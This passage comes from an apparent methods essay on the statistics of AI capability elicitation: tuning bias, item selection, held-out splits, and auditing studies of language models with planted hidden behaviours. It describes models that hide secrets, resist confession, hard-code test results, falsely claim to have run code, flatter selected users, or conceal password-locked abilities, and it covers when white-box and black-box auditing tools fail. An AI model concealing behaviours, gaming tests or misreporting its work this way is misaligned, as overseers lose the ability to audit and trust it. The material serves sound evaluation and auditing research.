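Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) showed in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that following the rule can make a test too conservative and so reduce its power. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds. In the case least favourable to the maximal model, the effect was the same for every person and item, so the random slopes were unnecessary. The model with only random intercepts detected the effect 45.5% of the time,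 against 36.4% for the maximal model. The maximal model's false positive rate was 3%, below the intended 5%.

They propose starting with the full model and removing terms that the data do not support. They use a significance level of 0.2 instead of 0.05, so a slope is dropped only when the evidence for it is quite weak. In their simulations, this recovered much of the lost power when slopes varied little, and the false-positive rate was not much above the maximal model's worst rate. Barr and colleagues had found a similar loss of power in their simulations but considered it negligible, and they worried that researchers would choose a simpler model because it gave a significant result.

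For elicitation experiments, Barr and colleagues have the better argument. Part of the power loss in the simulation came from slopes for people, which have no equivalent in an evaluation of one language model. The model that kept only the item slopes had a power of 40.3%, about 5 points below the simplest model, but it protects against the error that matters most for claims about new items. Removing a slope because the data do not support it is also risky with eight items, since real variation can easily go undetected in so few items.

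But a model that includes the slope can still give too many false positives. When Matuschek and colleagues reduced the experiment to 30 people and 10 items, even the maximal model did so over most of the range they tested. Ten items are too few to estimate the spread of the slopes well, and the test they used treats that estimate as precise.

Sometimes the software estimates a spread of exactly zero, called a singular fit. Mandujano Reyes got this result with simulated clusters of right and wrong answers that were only weakly related. The fitted model estimated both variance components as zero, which reduced it to an ordinary model without clusters, and the results showed no sign of clustering. He abandoned the mixed model for that simulation and computed the clustered standard errors directly. On a small set, an estimate of zero for item-by-method variation does not show that the method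 helps every item equally.

Having many results does not prevent these problems if they come from few items. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies where language models graded schoolchildren's short answers, but all 890 came from the same 10 exam questions. He fitted six statistical models of increasing complexity. The last had 175 parameters because it let performance on each question vary by study, language model and training approach, and allowed correlations between all 10 questions. The fourth had about 20 parameters and scored better on both standard criteria for weighing fit against complexity.

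Hardy then refitted the most complex model with Bayesian methods, and some conclusions changed:

| Estimated effect on agreement with human graders | Conventional fit, 95% interval | Bayesian fit, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style model instead of one with an encoder | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.04) | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.14) |
| Reading question instead of a more factual one | −0.23 (−0.26 to −0.21) | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03) |

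Both columns use the same data and model structure. In the first row, whether GPT-style models appear clearly worse as graders depends on the fitting method. In the second, the estimates agree, but the conventional interval is about one seventh as wide as the Bayesian one, which is implausibly narrow for a comparison between two groups of questions with only ten questions in total. Hardy chose the Bayesian fit to avoid this kind of overconfidence, and he advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects. His abstract nevertheless reports a figure of 0.37 for GPT-style models.

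### What the prior decides

The invented team could also fit a hierarchical Bayesian model, and it would have to choose a prior for τ, the spread of the true gains between items. Its eight gains say little about τ. If they came from a normal distribution, any value from about 16 to 58 points would be consistent with them. The interval for the average gain varies greatly over that range:

| Assumed spread of true gains, τ | Standard error of the average gain | 95% interval |
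|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.8 points | 6 to 21 points |
| 10 points | 5.2 points | 3 to 23 points |
| 16 points | 6.8 points | 0 to 27 points |
| 27 points (the estimate) | 10.3 points | −7 to 33 points |
| 58 points | 20.9 points | −28 to 54 points |

A Bayesian model averages over such rows, giving more weight to the values of τ that the prior and the data favour. A prior concentrated below 10 points could turn the result into a clear success, and a very wide one would make it look far from a success. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the prior gives the analyst a degree of freedom, but they see an advantage in stating assumptions openly. This helps only if the team chooses the prior before it sees the gains and shows how the result changes under other priors. The best source for a prior on τ would be earlier experiments that measured how much the gains from similar methods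 varied between similar items. Without them, a team with eight items will get a result that depends largely on its own assumption about τ.

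## How tuning and the choice of items inflate a gain

So far, the invented team has built one method, picked eight items without looking at any results and tested the method once. Real teams usually try several prompts or scaffolds and keep the best, and they often choose or drop items after seeing how a model does on them. These habits can make a method that has no effect appear to produce a gain, and the earlier standard errors do not account for this.

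### Keeping the best of several variants

Suppose the team writes ten variants of a prompt, none of which changes the average success rate over items of this kind. It measures each variant's gain on eight items, with a new-item standard error of 10.3 points, and keeps the variant with the largest gain. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The team can therefore expect the variant it keeps to show a gain of about 16 points by luck alone, which is more than the 13.1 points in the invented data.

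Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that researchers know it well from auctions, genetic studies and clinical trials but have hardly examined it in language model leaderboards, where the top score reflects luck as well as ability. The bias can arise without any training of the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it comes from choosing a prompt on the same data that the researcher then uses to report its performance.

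A significance test does not protect the team. With ten independent variants, a test with the correct 5% false-positive rate shows at least one significant improvement 22% of the time. The pooled z-test does so nearly 80% of the time because its standard error is smaller.

Variants of one prompt are rarely independent, though. The team tests them on the same items and compares them with the same baseline runs, so an unlucky baseline makes all ten look better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide each variant's error into a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part can't affect which variant wins, and it averages out to zero over repeated experiments. Only the variants' own errors inflate the winner's expected gain. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation r, then for variants with no true effect

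expected gain of the best = standard error × √(1 − r) × κ

where κ (kappa) is the average size of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and K is the number of variants. With a standard error of 10.3 points, the expected gains are:

| Variants tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 points | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |
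| 10 | 15.8 points | 11.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 25.8 points | 18.3 points | 8.2 points |

In the invented data, sharing the baseline runs would by itself give a correlation of only about 0.07 between variants. The correlation is higher when the variants help and hurt the same items. Hu and Tang's measurements imply a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.56 between rewrites of one instruction. At that level, the best of ten useless variants would still show a gain of 11 or 12 points. Even a very high correlation doesn't make the result trustworthy, because all ten variants will show a gain if the eight items happen to suit this style of prompt.

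If some variants really are better than others, part of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. The real share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true gains and e is the standard deviation of their own errors. If s is 5 points and e is 10.3 points, the real share is 19%.

A team that tries one change at a time and keeps each only if the score rises has the same problem. Suppose a change truly lowers the success rate by 10.3 points, one standard error. It will still appear to help about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 5 points in those cases.

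### What happens in automated tuning

Hu and Tang measured the inflation in programs that had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, fixed set of selection items. The researchers measured real progress on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

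Some runs reported progress without making any. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, four runs with 16 selection items reported an average gain of 12.5 points at classifying questions, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, showed an improvement of 18.8 points on its 16 validation items for a task of sorting bank customers' queries, when the held-out improvement was 1.2 points. (The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so this finding does not discredit its published gains.)

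Stricter rules for accepting a change did not lead to better instructions overall than keeping whatever scored higher. Hu and Tang tried significance tests, a Bayesian threshold and a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the selection set. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the search had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, and took a tenth as many evaluations as the search with 16 items. A single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, as large as a typical gain. These experiments covered only instructions, and Hu and Tang expect more inflation on tasks where runs are more random, as agent tasks often are.

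Rerunning the winning variant on the same items is a poor substitute for testing it on new ones. Fresh runs would remove only the part of the gain that came from lucky runs, and the items might still happen to favour the winner. If ten independent variants had no real effect, the expected gain of the best one would fall only from about 16 points to about 14.

When new items are too expensive, a team can split its existing items many times, each time choosing a variant on one part and scoring it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops such a procedure for prompt searches. The procedure's average error stayed below 0.1 percentage points at every search budget tested, but repeated splitting cannot add kinds of items that the set lacks.

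### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that compares several methods also has many chances to find a false difference. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. The rate is lower because tests that share a model tend to give false positives together. A model that was lucky on these questions looks better than several others at once.

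The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which in this case lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083 and reduced the rate to 4.2%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests the single hypothesis that all four models are equal, had a rate of 5.2%. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with this overall test and comparing pairs, with a correction, only if it finds a difference.

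With only a few items, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. The Bonferroni threshold for ten variants is 0.005, but the smallest p-value that the sign-flip test can give on eight items is 0.008, so a variant could beat the baseline on all eight and still miss the threshold. The t-test has no such limit, but with a standard error of 10.3 points, the gain would have to be more than 41 points.

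Correction also doesn't shrink the reported gain. It makes the team less likely to claim that a useless variant works, but a variant that passes the stricter threshold by luck will show a larger false gain than one that passed the old threshold. The number of tests also has to include variants the team abandoned. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, which would let a reader count them.

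### Choosing items that the baseline failed

A team that wants to leave room for improvement may run the baseline once on each item and keep only the items it failed. Some of those failures were bad luck. The baseline solves item H in 45% of runs, so H has a 55% chance of being kept, and the baseline will often solve it on the next attempt.

Again let b be an item's success rate with the baseline. The chance that the item fails the first run is 1 − b, and the chance that it fails the first run and then succeeds on the second is b(1 − b). If the observed rates are the true ones, the average success rate when the team reruns the baseline on the selected items is about

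Σ b(1 − b) / Σ (1 − b) = 0.925 / 4.6 = 20%

The baseline scored 0% on these items in the first run and scores about 20% in the second, although it has not changed. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. For a large pool of items, the success rate on the second run is μ(1 − ρ), where μ is the average success rate across the whole pool and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The second run therefore scores 0% if every failure is permanent (ρ = 1) and μ if every failure is due to chance (ρ = 0).

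Suppose the team runs its new method on the selected items and compares the result with the baseline's first run. The success rate would rise from 0% to about 40%, but half of this gain would have occurred without the method. Requiring more failures before selecting an item reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After three failures in a row, the unchanged baseline would still score about 11% on the next run.

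The remedy is to discard the selection run and give both arms fresh runs on the selected items. In the invented data, this would show a gain of about 20 points. That figure is correct for items selected this way, but it exceeds the 13.1 points for the full set because selection favours D and E, where the baseline is weak and the method helps most. A team that reports it has to say that it applies to items the baseline tends to fail.

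Rerunning failures can mislead in the same way. If the team gave every failed baseline run a second attempt and counted a success on either attempt, the baseline's score would rise from 42.5% to 54.1%. That increase of 11.6 points is almost as large as the method's gain. If a team reruns the method's failures, perhaps because some of them looked like crashes, it has to rerun the baseline's failures too.

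### Fitting the method to known failures

People who build elicitation methods usually read transcripts of failed runs on a set of items, called the development set, and change the method to prevent those failures. Some changes will also help on other items, but others will suit only the items that prompted them. If an agent saves its answer in the wrong folder, a builder can tell it to reread the instructions about file locations or tell it the name of the correct folder. Both changes fix the failure, but the second won't help on any task that uses a different folder.

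*TransHarness* (2026) notes that when an automatic method revises an agent scaffold, or "harness", using the scaffold's results on a set of tasks, a correction may be specific to one task even when the underlying failure occurs in many. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that several recent methods search for a better scaffold on a benchmark and then report their score on the same benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether the scaffold has improved or has only been fitted to that benchmark.

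In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), two methods tuned scaffolds on part of each of five benchmarks, and the tuned scaffolds always had a lower pass rate on the remaining tasks. The lower pass rate alone doesn't show that the gain was false, because the held-out tasks might be harder. Checking whether the gain is real requires comparing the tuned scaffold with the original one on the same held-out tasks.

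Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They revised a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. Compared with the original scaffold, the success rate changed by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini.

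They conclude that the method overfits severely. The results show that any general benefit was small, but they are weaker evidence of overfitting. Each success rate averages two runs on 34 tasks, so changes of this size are about one run in 68. The experiment could easily have missed a true gain of five points. The gain was also modest when Wang and colleagues tuned and tested the scaffold on the same tasks, averaging 2.1 points for a single attempt.

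Their other comparison suggests that many of the reported successes came from making several attempts at each task. When the researchers counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests, the attempts made while revising the scaffold solved 79.0% of the tasks, while five attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0%.

Fitting a scaffold to one item can be reasonable when the aim is only to do well on that item. Wang and colleagues did this on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its scaffold while playing each game. The average score was 77.5, compared with 43.3 for repeated play with a fixed scaffold. To claim that the gain extends to other items, a builder needs a held-out set that nobody looks at until the method is frozen.

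### Development suites and test suites

METR's elicitation guidelines use two suites of tasks, one for development and one for testing. The evaluator looks for the most important causes of failure on the development suite, tries to fix them, and repeats. This stops once the evaluator has fixed all the spurious failures, such as bugs, and dealt with every major type of failure or at least the top five. The evaluator then scores the agent on the test suite. At this stage, the evaluator may still fix bugs and rerun the affected tasks, but must count the model's real failures as failures.

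METR treats a much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite as a sign of overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two. In that case it advises testing a version of the agent less closely fitted to the development suite, to check whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

This sign is unreliable with few items. If the invented team split its eight items at random into two groups of four, the baseline's success rates on the two groups would typically differ by about 27 points, even without tuning. The elicitation gains would typically differ by about 20 points.

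Allowing repairs during the test, as the guidelines do, also suits METR's purpose better than the invented team's. METR wants to avoid underestimating what a model can do, so it has little reason to object when repairs raise the score. In a comparison with a baseline, repairing only one arm would bias the gain.

In July 2025, AISI described the checklist its researchers follow. They establish an appropriate baseline, name a specific type of analysis and conduct a pilot study. Naming the analysis matters because the invented team could otherwise choose between the pooled test (p = 0.02) and the new-item test (p = 0.24) after seeing both results.

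The protocol also covers train-test distribution shift, where the held-out items differ in kind from those used for tuning, and data leakage, where information about the held-out items reaches the method, for instance because a builder has read their transcripts. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones. The institute says it does this to prevent duplicated effort and refine its approach. Reporting failures also helps against the winner's curse, because colleagues who know that nine variants failed can take that into account when judging the tenth.

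NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. NAAIMES calls tuning on the items used for the reported result one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, and refers readers to the institute's protocol for more detail.

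When the evaluation set is small, the number of items in the final set matters too. A quarter of the invented team's items is two items. If gains on those items vary as much as the team's other gains, their average has a standard error of about 20 points. The team would need about 34 held-out items to reduce this to 5 points.

### Splitting by source

A held-out set can only test a method on the kinds of item it contains. Suppose D and E come from the same codebase, the other six items each come from a different one, and the method works by telling the agent about a quirk of D and E's codebase. If the team randomly splits the eight items into two halves, D and E end up in different halves four times out of seven. In those splits, the builder learns about the quirk from one of them, and the method succeeds on the other. The gain on the held-out half then averages 13.1 points, the same as on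 the full set.

That result is evidence that the method helps on further tasks from the sources the team already has, but it provides almost no information about tasks from other codebases. If the team instead keeps all items from one source together and puts D and E in the development half, the held-out half consists of four of the other items, whose average gain is −2.5 points.

The right split therefore depends on the claim. A random split is appropriate for a company whose future tasks will come from the same codebases. For a claim about new codebases or task families, the split has to keep each codebase or family whole. *TransHarness* goes further and tunes on a separate set of tasks that differs from the target benchmarks in code repositories, task types and application areas. Splitting by source gives a less precise result than a random split because each part has fewer independent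 groups, but a random split tests only the easier case of new tasks from familiar sources.

### When evaluators want the strongest result

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have good reason to pick the best variant. METR tells evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the highest-performing one, and notes that users of a widely deployed model may try many approaches. If one prompt in ten reliably gets a model to complete an attack, that is enough to show that the model can complete it, so a selected method can set a lower bound on what the model can do.

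The winner's measured success rate is not a safe lower bound on the best achievable rate. If each variant's measured rate is correct on average, the highest of them is on average at least as high as the best variant's true rate, and usually higher. Fresh runs of the chosen variant solve this problem for the items tested, because they give an unbiased estimate of its true rate on those items, and the best achievable rate cannot be lower than that true rate. A lower bound for other items requires testing on new items.

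The variant with the highest average success rate also does not always solve the most different items. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes solving tasks more often that the baseline already solves from solving additional tasks. It transferred an optimised scaffold for classifying text to other datasets and allowed 64 attempts per item. On every dataset, the optimised scaffold solved fewer items at least once than the original scaffold did, even though its success rate on a single attempt was slightly higher on two of them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all should therefore check the discarded variants as well.

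Treating a low score as an upper limit on risk requires assuming that no attacker will elicit much more from the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* examines the assumptions behind using prompting and fine-tuning to set such a limit, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

The selected result is still not a sound estimate of the method's average gain. If a team compares the best of ten elaborate prompts with a single plain one, the difference includes the effect of having ten tries as well as the effect of the elaborate prompts. Using the best of ten plain prompts as the baseline would make the comparison fairer, because both arms would then benefit from selection. The team would then need to run the two winners on held-out items to measure the gain.

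## What happened when elicitation methods met new test models

In research on concealed knowledge, showing that an elicitation method generalises requires testing it, unchanged, on new models with planted secrets or habits. Since late 2025, researchers have tried largely the same techniques on several collections of these models, with quite different results.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models, each with a different kind of secret. The three Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The two User Gender models, one for each gender, conceal what they know about the user's gender. The third family is a single model that receives an encoded instruction with each request, for example to reply in three sentences. It follows the instruction but will not reveal it.

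The auditor was a smaller language model that was given the kind of secret to look for. In each trial, it was also given one message to the test model and the reply. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. GPT-4 graded the guesses at an instruction for similarity in meaning. The auditor had only this exchange in the baseline, and also had the output of an elicitation technique in the other arms.

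Some of the techniques are black-box, meaning they use only the model's input and output text. With prefilling, someone writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. With user-persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. White-box techniques read the model's internal activity. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict from the activity of a middle layer, and a sparse autoencoder splits the activity into many features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning.

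When the messages asked directly for the secret, prefilling and user-persona sampling let the auditor identify it more than 90% of the time in two families, User Gender and encoded instructions. For gender, that is at least about 40 points above a blind guess. The white-box techniques also beat the baseline in these two families, but by less. Adding random noise to the model's activity and showing it many examples of assistants that reveal secrets both had little effect.

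In the Taboo family, every technique was largely ineffective on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues think this was because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed one English word. Success improved notably when they combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language, a fix that suits a secret word but would not help with a secret gender.

On ordinary questions, where the replies contain clues, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The researchers also took the same readings from the original models, which had no secret. Those readings did not help, apart from a weak signal for the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from the planted secret.

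The results for User Gender and for Taboo each come from 1,000 exchanges (100 prompts with ten replies each). That is plenty for a claim about these particular models, but the evidence for a claim about other kinds of secret comes from only three families. Even if the three were a random sample, success in two of them would be consistent with the techniques working on anywhere from 9% to 99% of such families.

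The results also depended on how the researchers planted the secret. For an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret, which made white-box techniques unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the later version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. Testing the original models on more prompts would not have corrected the first draft's overestimate of the white-box techniques.

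### Fourteen behaviours, each planted in four ways

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they trained their models. They trained in each of 14 behaviours, which range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either documents or conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them examples of keeping quiet or, for a stronger effect, by penalising confessions as well.

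The auditor here is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that is not told what kind of behaviour to look for. It can always hold ordinary conversations with the test model, and in every condition except the baseline it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour.

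| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User-persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, not scaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without a conversation format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool runs them all and returns the results. Petri is a separate auditing agent that had already talked to each test model, so the investigating agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Steering towards honesty changes the model's internal activity by adding a pattern associated with honest answers.

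The best tool gained 22.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues give no confidence interval for this in their text. Pooling the 896 runs per arm gives a standard error of 2.3 points, but a claim about new behaviours has a sample of only 14 items. A t-test on the average gains for the 14 behaviours would still be significant unless their standard deviation was above 39 points. That would be a very wide spread, so the average gain would probably hold for more behaviours of this sort planted in the same four ways.

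The gain from scaffolded text completion would not necessarily hold for other ways of planting hidden behaviours. On models trained on documents, the method succeeded in 86.6% of runs with weaker concealment training and 82.6% with stronger. The published rates imply a gain of at least 41 points on these models and at most about 4 on models trained on conversations, so more than nine in ten of the extra successes came from the document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion resembles the format of the training documents.

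If two teams had each used only one of the planting methods, with the same 14 behaviours and 448 runs per tool, one would have reported a gain of more than 40 points and the other almost none. Neither team could have discovered the other result from its own data, because the planting method did not vary within it. The 56 models cover only two planting methods, so they provide a sample of two for a claim about a third.

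The gains also differed between behaviours. When the behaviour was deferring to users who are wrong, the transcripts from Petri raised success from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but when it was a strong concern for animal welfare, they lowered success from 60 of 64 to 37. An ordinary significance test on either behaviour alone gives a p-value well below 0.001, although the effects are in opposite directions.

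The agent's transcripts suggest why. Agents that read the summaries questioned the test model about a third as often as baseline agents did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, but its longer conversations can expose behaviours that a single question often misses. With other scenarios, Petri would probably help or hurt on a different set of behaviours.

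### Stronger training against confession

White-box tools did best on the easiest models. The table gives the average difference from the baseline for five such tools, in percentage points:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker concealment training | Stronger concealment training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than the baseline, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, or about five runs in 224. Even if none of the tools helped, the best of the twelve could easily lead by that much by chance.

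One reason may be that Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools only on models with the weaker concealment training. They used 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours and both planting methods, to choose settings such as the steering strength and the threshold for discarding noisy features. The tools may therefore have been less suited to the models with stronger training.

The published figures imply that the baseline agent's success rate hardly changed, from about 37% on the models with weaker training to 34% on those with stronger training, so stronger training probably did not simply make every model harder to audit. However, the white-box tools lost their advantage on the models with stronger training. This fits the explanation that the tools' settings suited the development models too closely, though stronger training may also have weakened the internal traces that the tools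 detect. Tuning the tools on a few of the models with stronger training and testing them on the rest would help to separate the two explanations.

The overall success rates also include the 12 development models, one of which is a prominent example in favour of white-box tools. This model learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The baseline agent identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 when it used sparse autoencoders and 14 when it used activation oracles. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. That model alone adds 5.8 percentage points to their average gain on the 14 models trained in the same way. Activation oracles beat the baseline on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which is close to what would be expected from a tool with no effect.

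In another example, from outside the development set, some models give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The baseline agent rarely discovered this, but with scaffolded user-persona sampling it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When the models wrote messages as the user, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. This mechanism suggests the tool should also work on other behaviours that depend on who the user is, which could be tested with new models.

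The stronger concealment training also caused an error that many models shared. In the first version of the experiment, about 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. As a result, the models sometimes invented a reply from the user and continued the conversation alone. The researchers found this in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, and all but five of those came from models with the stronger training. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. If they had missed the error, it could have distorted the results for up to 28 test models, and an analysis that treated those models as independent would not have accounted for this.

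### The same techniques in both studies

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in the study by Cywiński and colleagues, but helped little on any type of model in *AuditBench*. Prefilling and user-persona sampling did well in both studies, although in *AuditBench* only with scaffolding. The two studies also differ in several other ways, so these results are not enough to conclude that black-box techniques generalise and white-box ones do not.

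The baselines differed greatly. An auditor that sees a single exchange has a lot to gain from any further information, while an agent that can question the model at length may already have found what a tool would reveal. The simpler auditor also had a known type of target, such as a secret word. The logit lens produces a list of words, so it suits that task well. It is less obvious how a list of words would expose one of the 14 behaviours, a tendency to become more and more cheerful during a conversation.

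In the earlier study, the researchers ran the techniques themselves and gave the auditor the output. In *AuditBench*, the agent had to decide when and how to use a tool, and it never used unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the test model would probably have written anyway. The poor results of the unscaffolded tools are therefore partly due to how the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, used them, and a more capable agent might do better.

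An agent can also fail to interpret good evidence. One test model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this failure to turn a tool's useful output into success.

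Even the apparent success of prefilling and user-persona sampling in both studies is hard to interpret, because the scaffolded versions add both the technique and a second model that writes dozens of varied inputs. The baseline agent had no comparable help with ordinary questions. Petri came closest to providing this help, but its scenarios had a narrow focus. An arm in which a second model wrote 100 ordinary questions would show how much of the gain came from the technique. Three researchers also worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

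### A fine-tuning test on seven selected models

A third group reused some of the *AuditBench* behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test based on how easily a model learns. The auditor fine-tunes a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a small random share of the trainable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. If the model already has the behaviour in a hidden form, it should pick it up even under this restriction, while a model without it should struggle. The measure is

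recovered elicitability = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.

They first built five models that misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers, along with five controls that never misbehave. Prefilling and prompts that cast the model as someone other than an assistant could not distinguish the two groups, although both had done well on some of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained. The new test could distinguish them, because every misbehaving model learned its own behaviour faster than its control did when the researchers updated 5% of the parameters.

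Kane and colleagues then turned to 13 *AuditBench* models built on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model than the Llama model behind the main results. These had been trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the combination that was hardest to audit in the Llama version. Before applying their method, they checked whether each model had its intended behaviour. Under their preregistered criteria, a model qualified if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and if the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen model was entirely above 20 points. Seven models qualified, and the fine-tuning test distinguished all seven from the original model.

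The filter did not depend on how well the fine-tuning test worked, so it did not pick out the models on which the test succeeded. Excluding a test model because the planting failed is also reasonable, since there would be nothing to find. If the seven were a random sample of models that meet the criteria, success on all of them would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 59% to 100% for the share of such models on which the test works.

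The claim does not extend to the six models that failed the filter. Their behaviours included subtle self-promotion, loyalty to Russian interests and a habit of writing reward functions with loopholes. Some of these may have been absent from the Qwen models, but others may have been present but too weak or too rare to meet the criteria, and an auditor would particularly want to find those. If the test were to fail on all six, its success rate over the 13 models would be 54%, with an interval of 25% to 81%.

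The seven models might also have learned faster because their *AuditBench* training made them easier to change in general, since the control, the original Qwen model, had undergone none of that training. Kane and colleagues addressed this problem in their own five models by using controls that had similar training without the misbehaviour, and by trying to teach each model the other four behaviours. Four of the five models nearly reached the full fine-tuning score on their own behaviour, but not on the others. The same cross-check on the seven *AuditBench* models would show whether their faster learning is equally specific to their own behaviours.

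The confidence intervals on the seven models' learning curves come from resampling the training seeds and the evaluation prompts, so they support claims about only those seven models.

The best share of parameters also varied. It was 10% to 20% for the *AuditBench* models, 3% to 10% for most of the group's own models, and 15% to 25% for Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. An auditor with a new model would have to try several shares, and each additional try raises the chance of seeing a difference by luck.

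Gemma's distress and a newer Qwen model's occasional false claims to have run code are useful evidence because nobody planted either behaviour for the experiment. With 5% of the parameters, the Qwen model recovered 64% of its full score for the false claims, and none for two other behaviours that a large search had failed to find in it. Kane and colleagues say they have not shown that the method is a reliable auditing tool. They have not measured its false-positive or false-negative rates, and an auditor must suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it.

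### Hidden abilities

Fine-tuning also did well in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which tested techniques on models with a hidden ability. Some models were password-locked, meaning they performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Others used a new design based on circuit-breaking, which made the ability harder to elicit. A technique succeeded if it recovered the ability without the password.

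On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, while steering their internal activity did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the new kind. An evaluator who had tried prompting only on multiple-choice questions could have concluded that it was sufficient, however many questions they used and even if they tested both kinds of model. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning where possible and suggests that combining techniques improves elicitation. These results are a sound reason not to rely on prompting alone, but two kinds of task are too few to show how often fine-tuning would be necessary elsewhere.

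### Eliciting answers without correct labels

Fine-tuning normally requires examples with correct answers, which people may be unable to provide for very hard tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples instead. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, as measured by

score = α × Σ log P(label of example i, given all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

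P is the probability that the model assigns to a label, and α sets the weight of the first part, which rewards labels that the model can predict from one another. The second part prevents simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Without it, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

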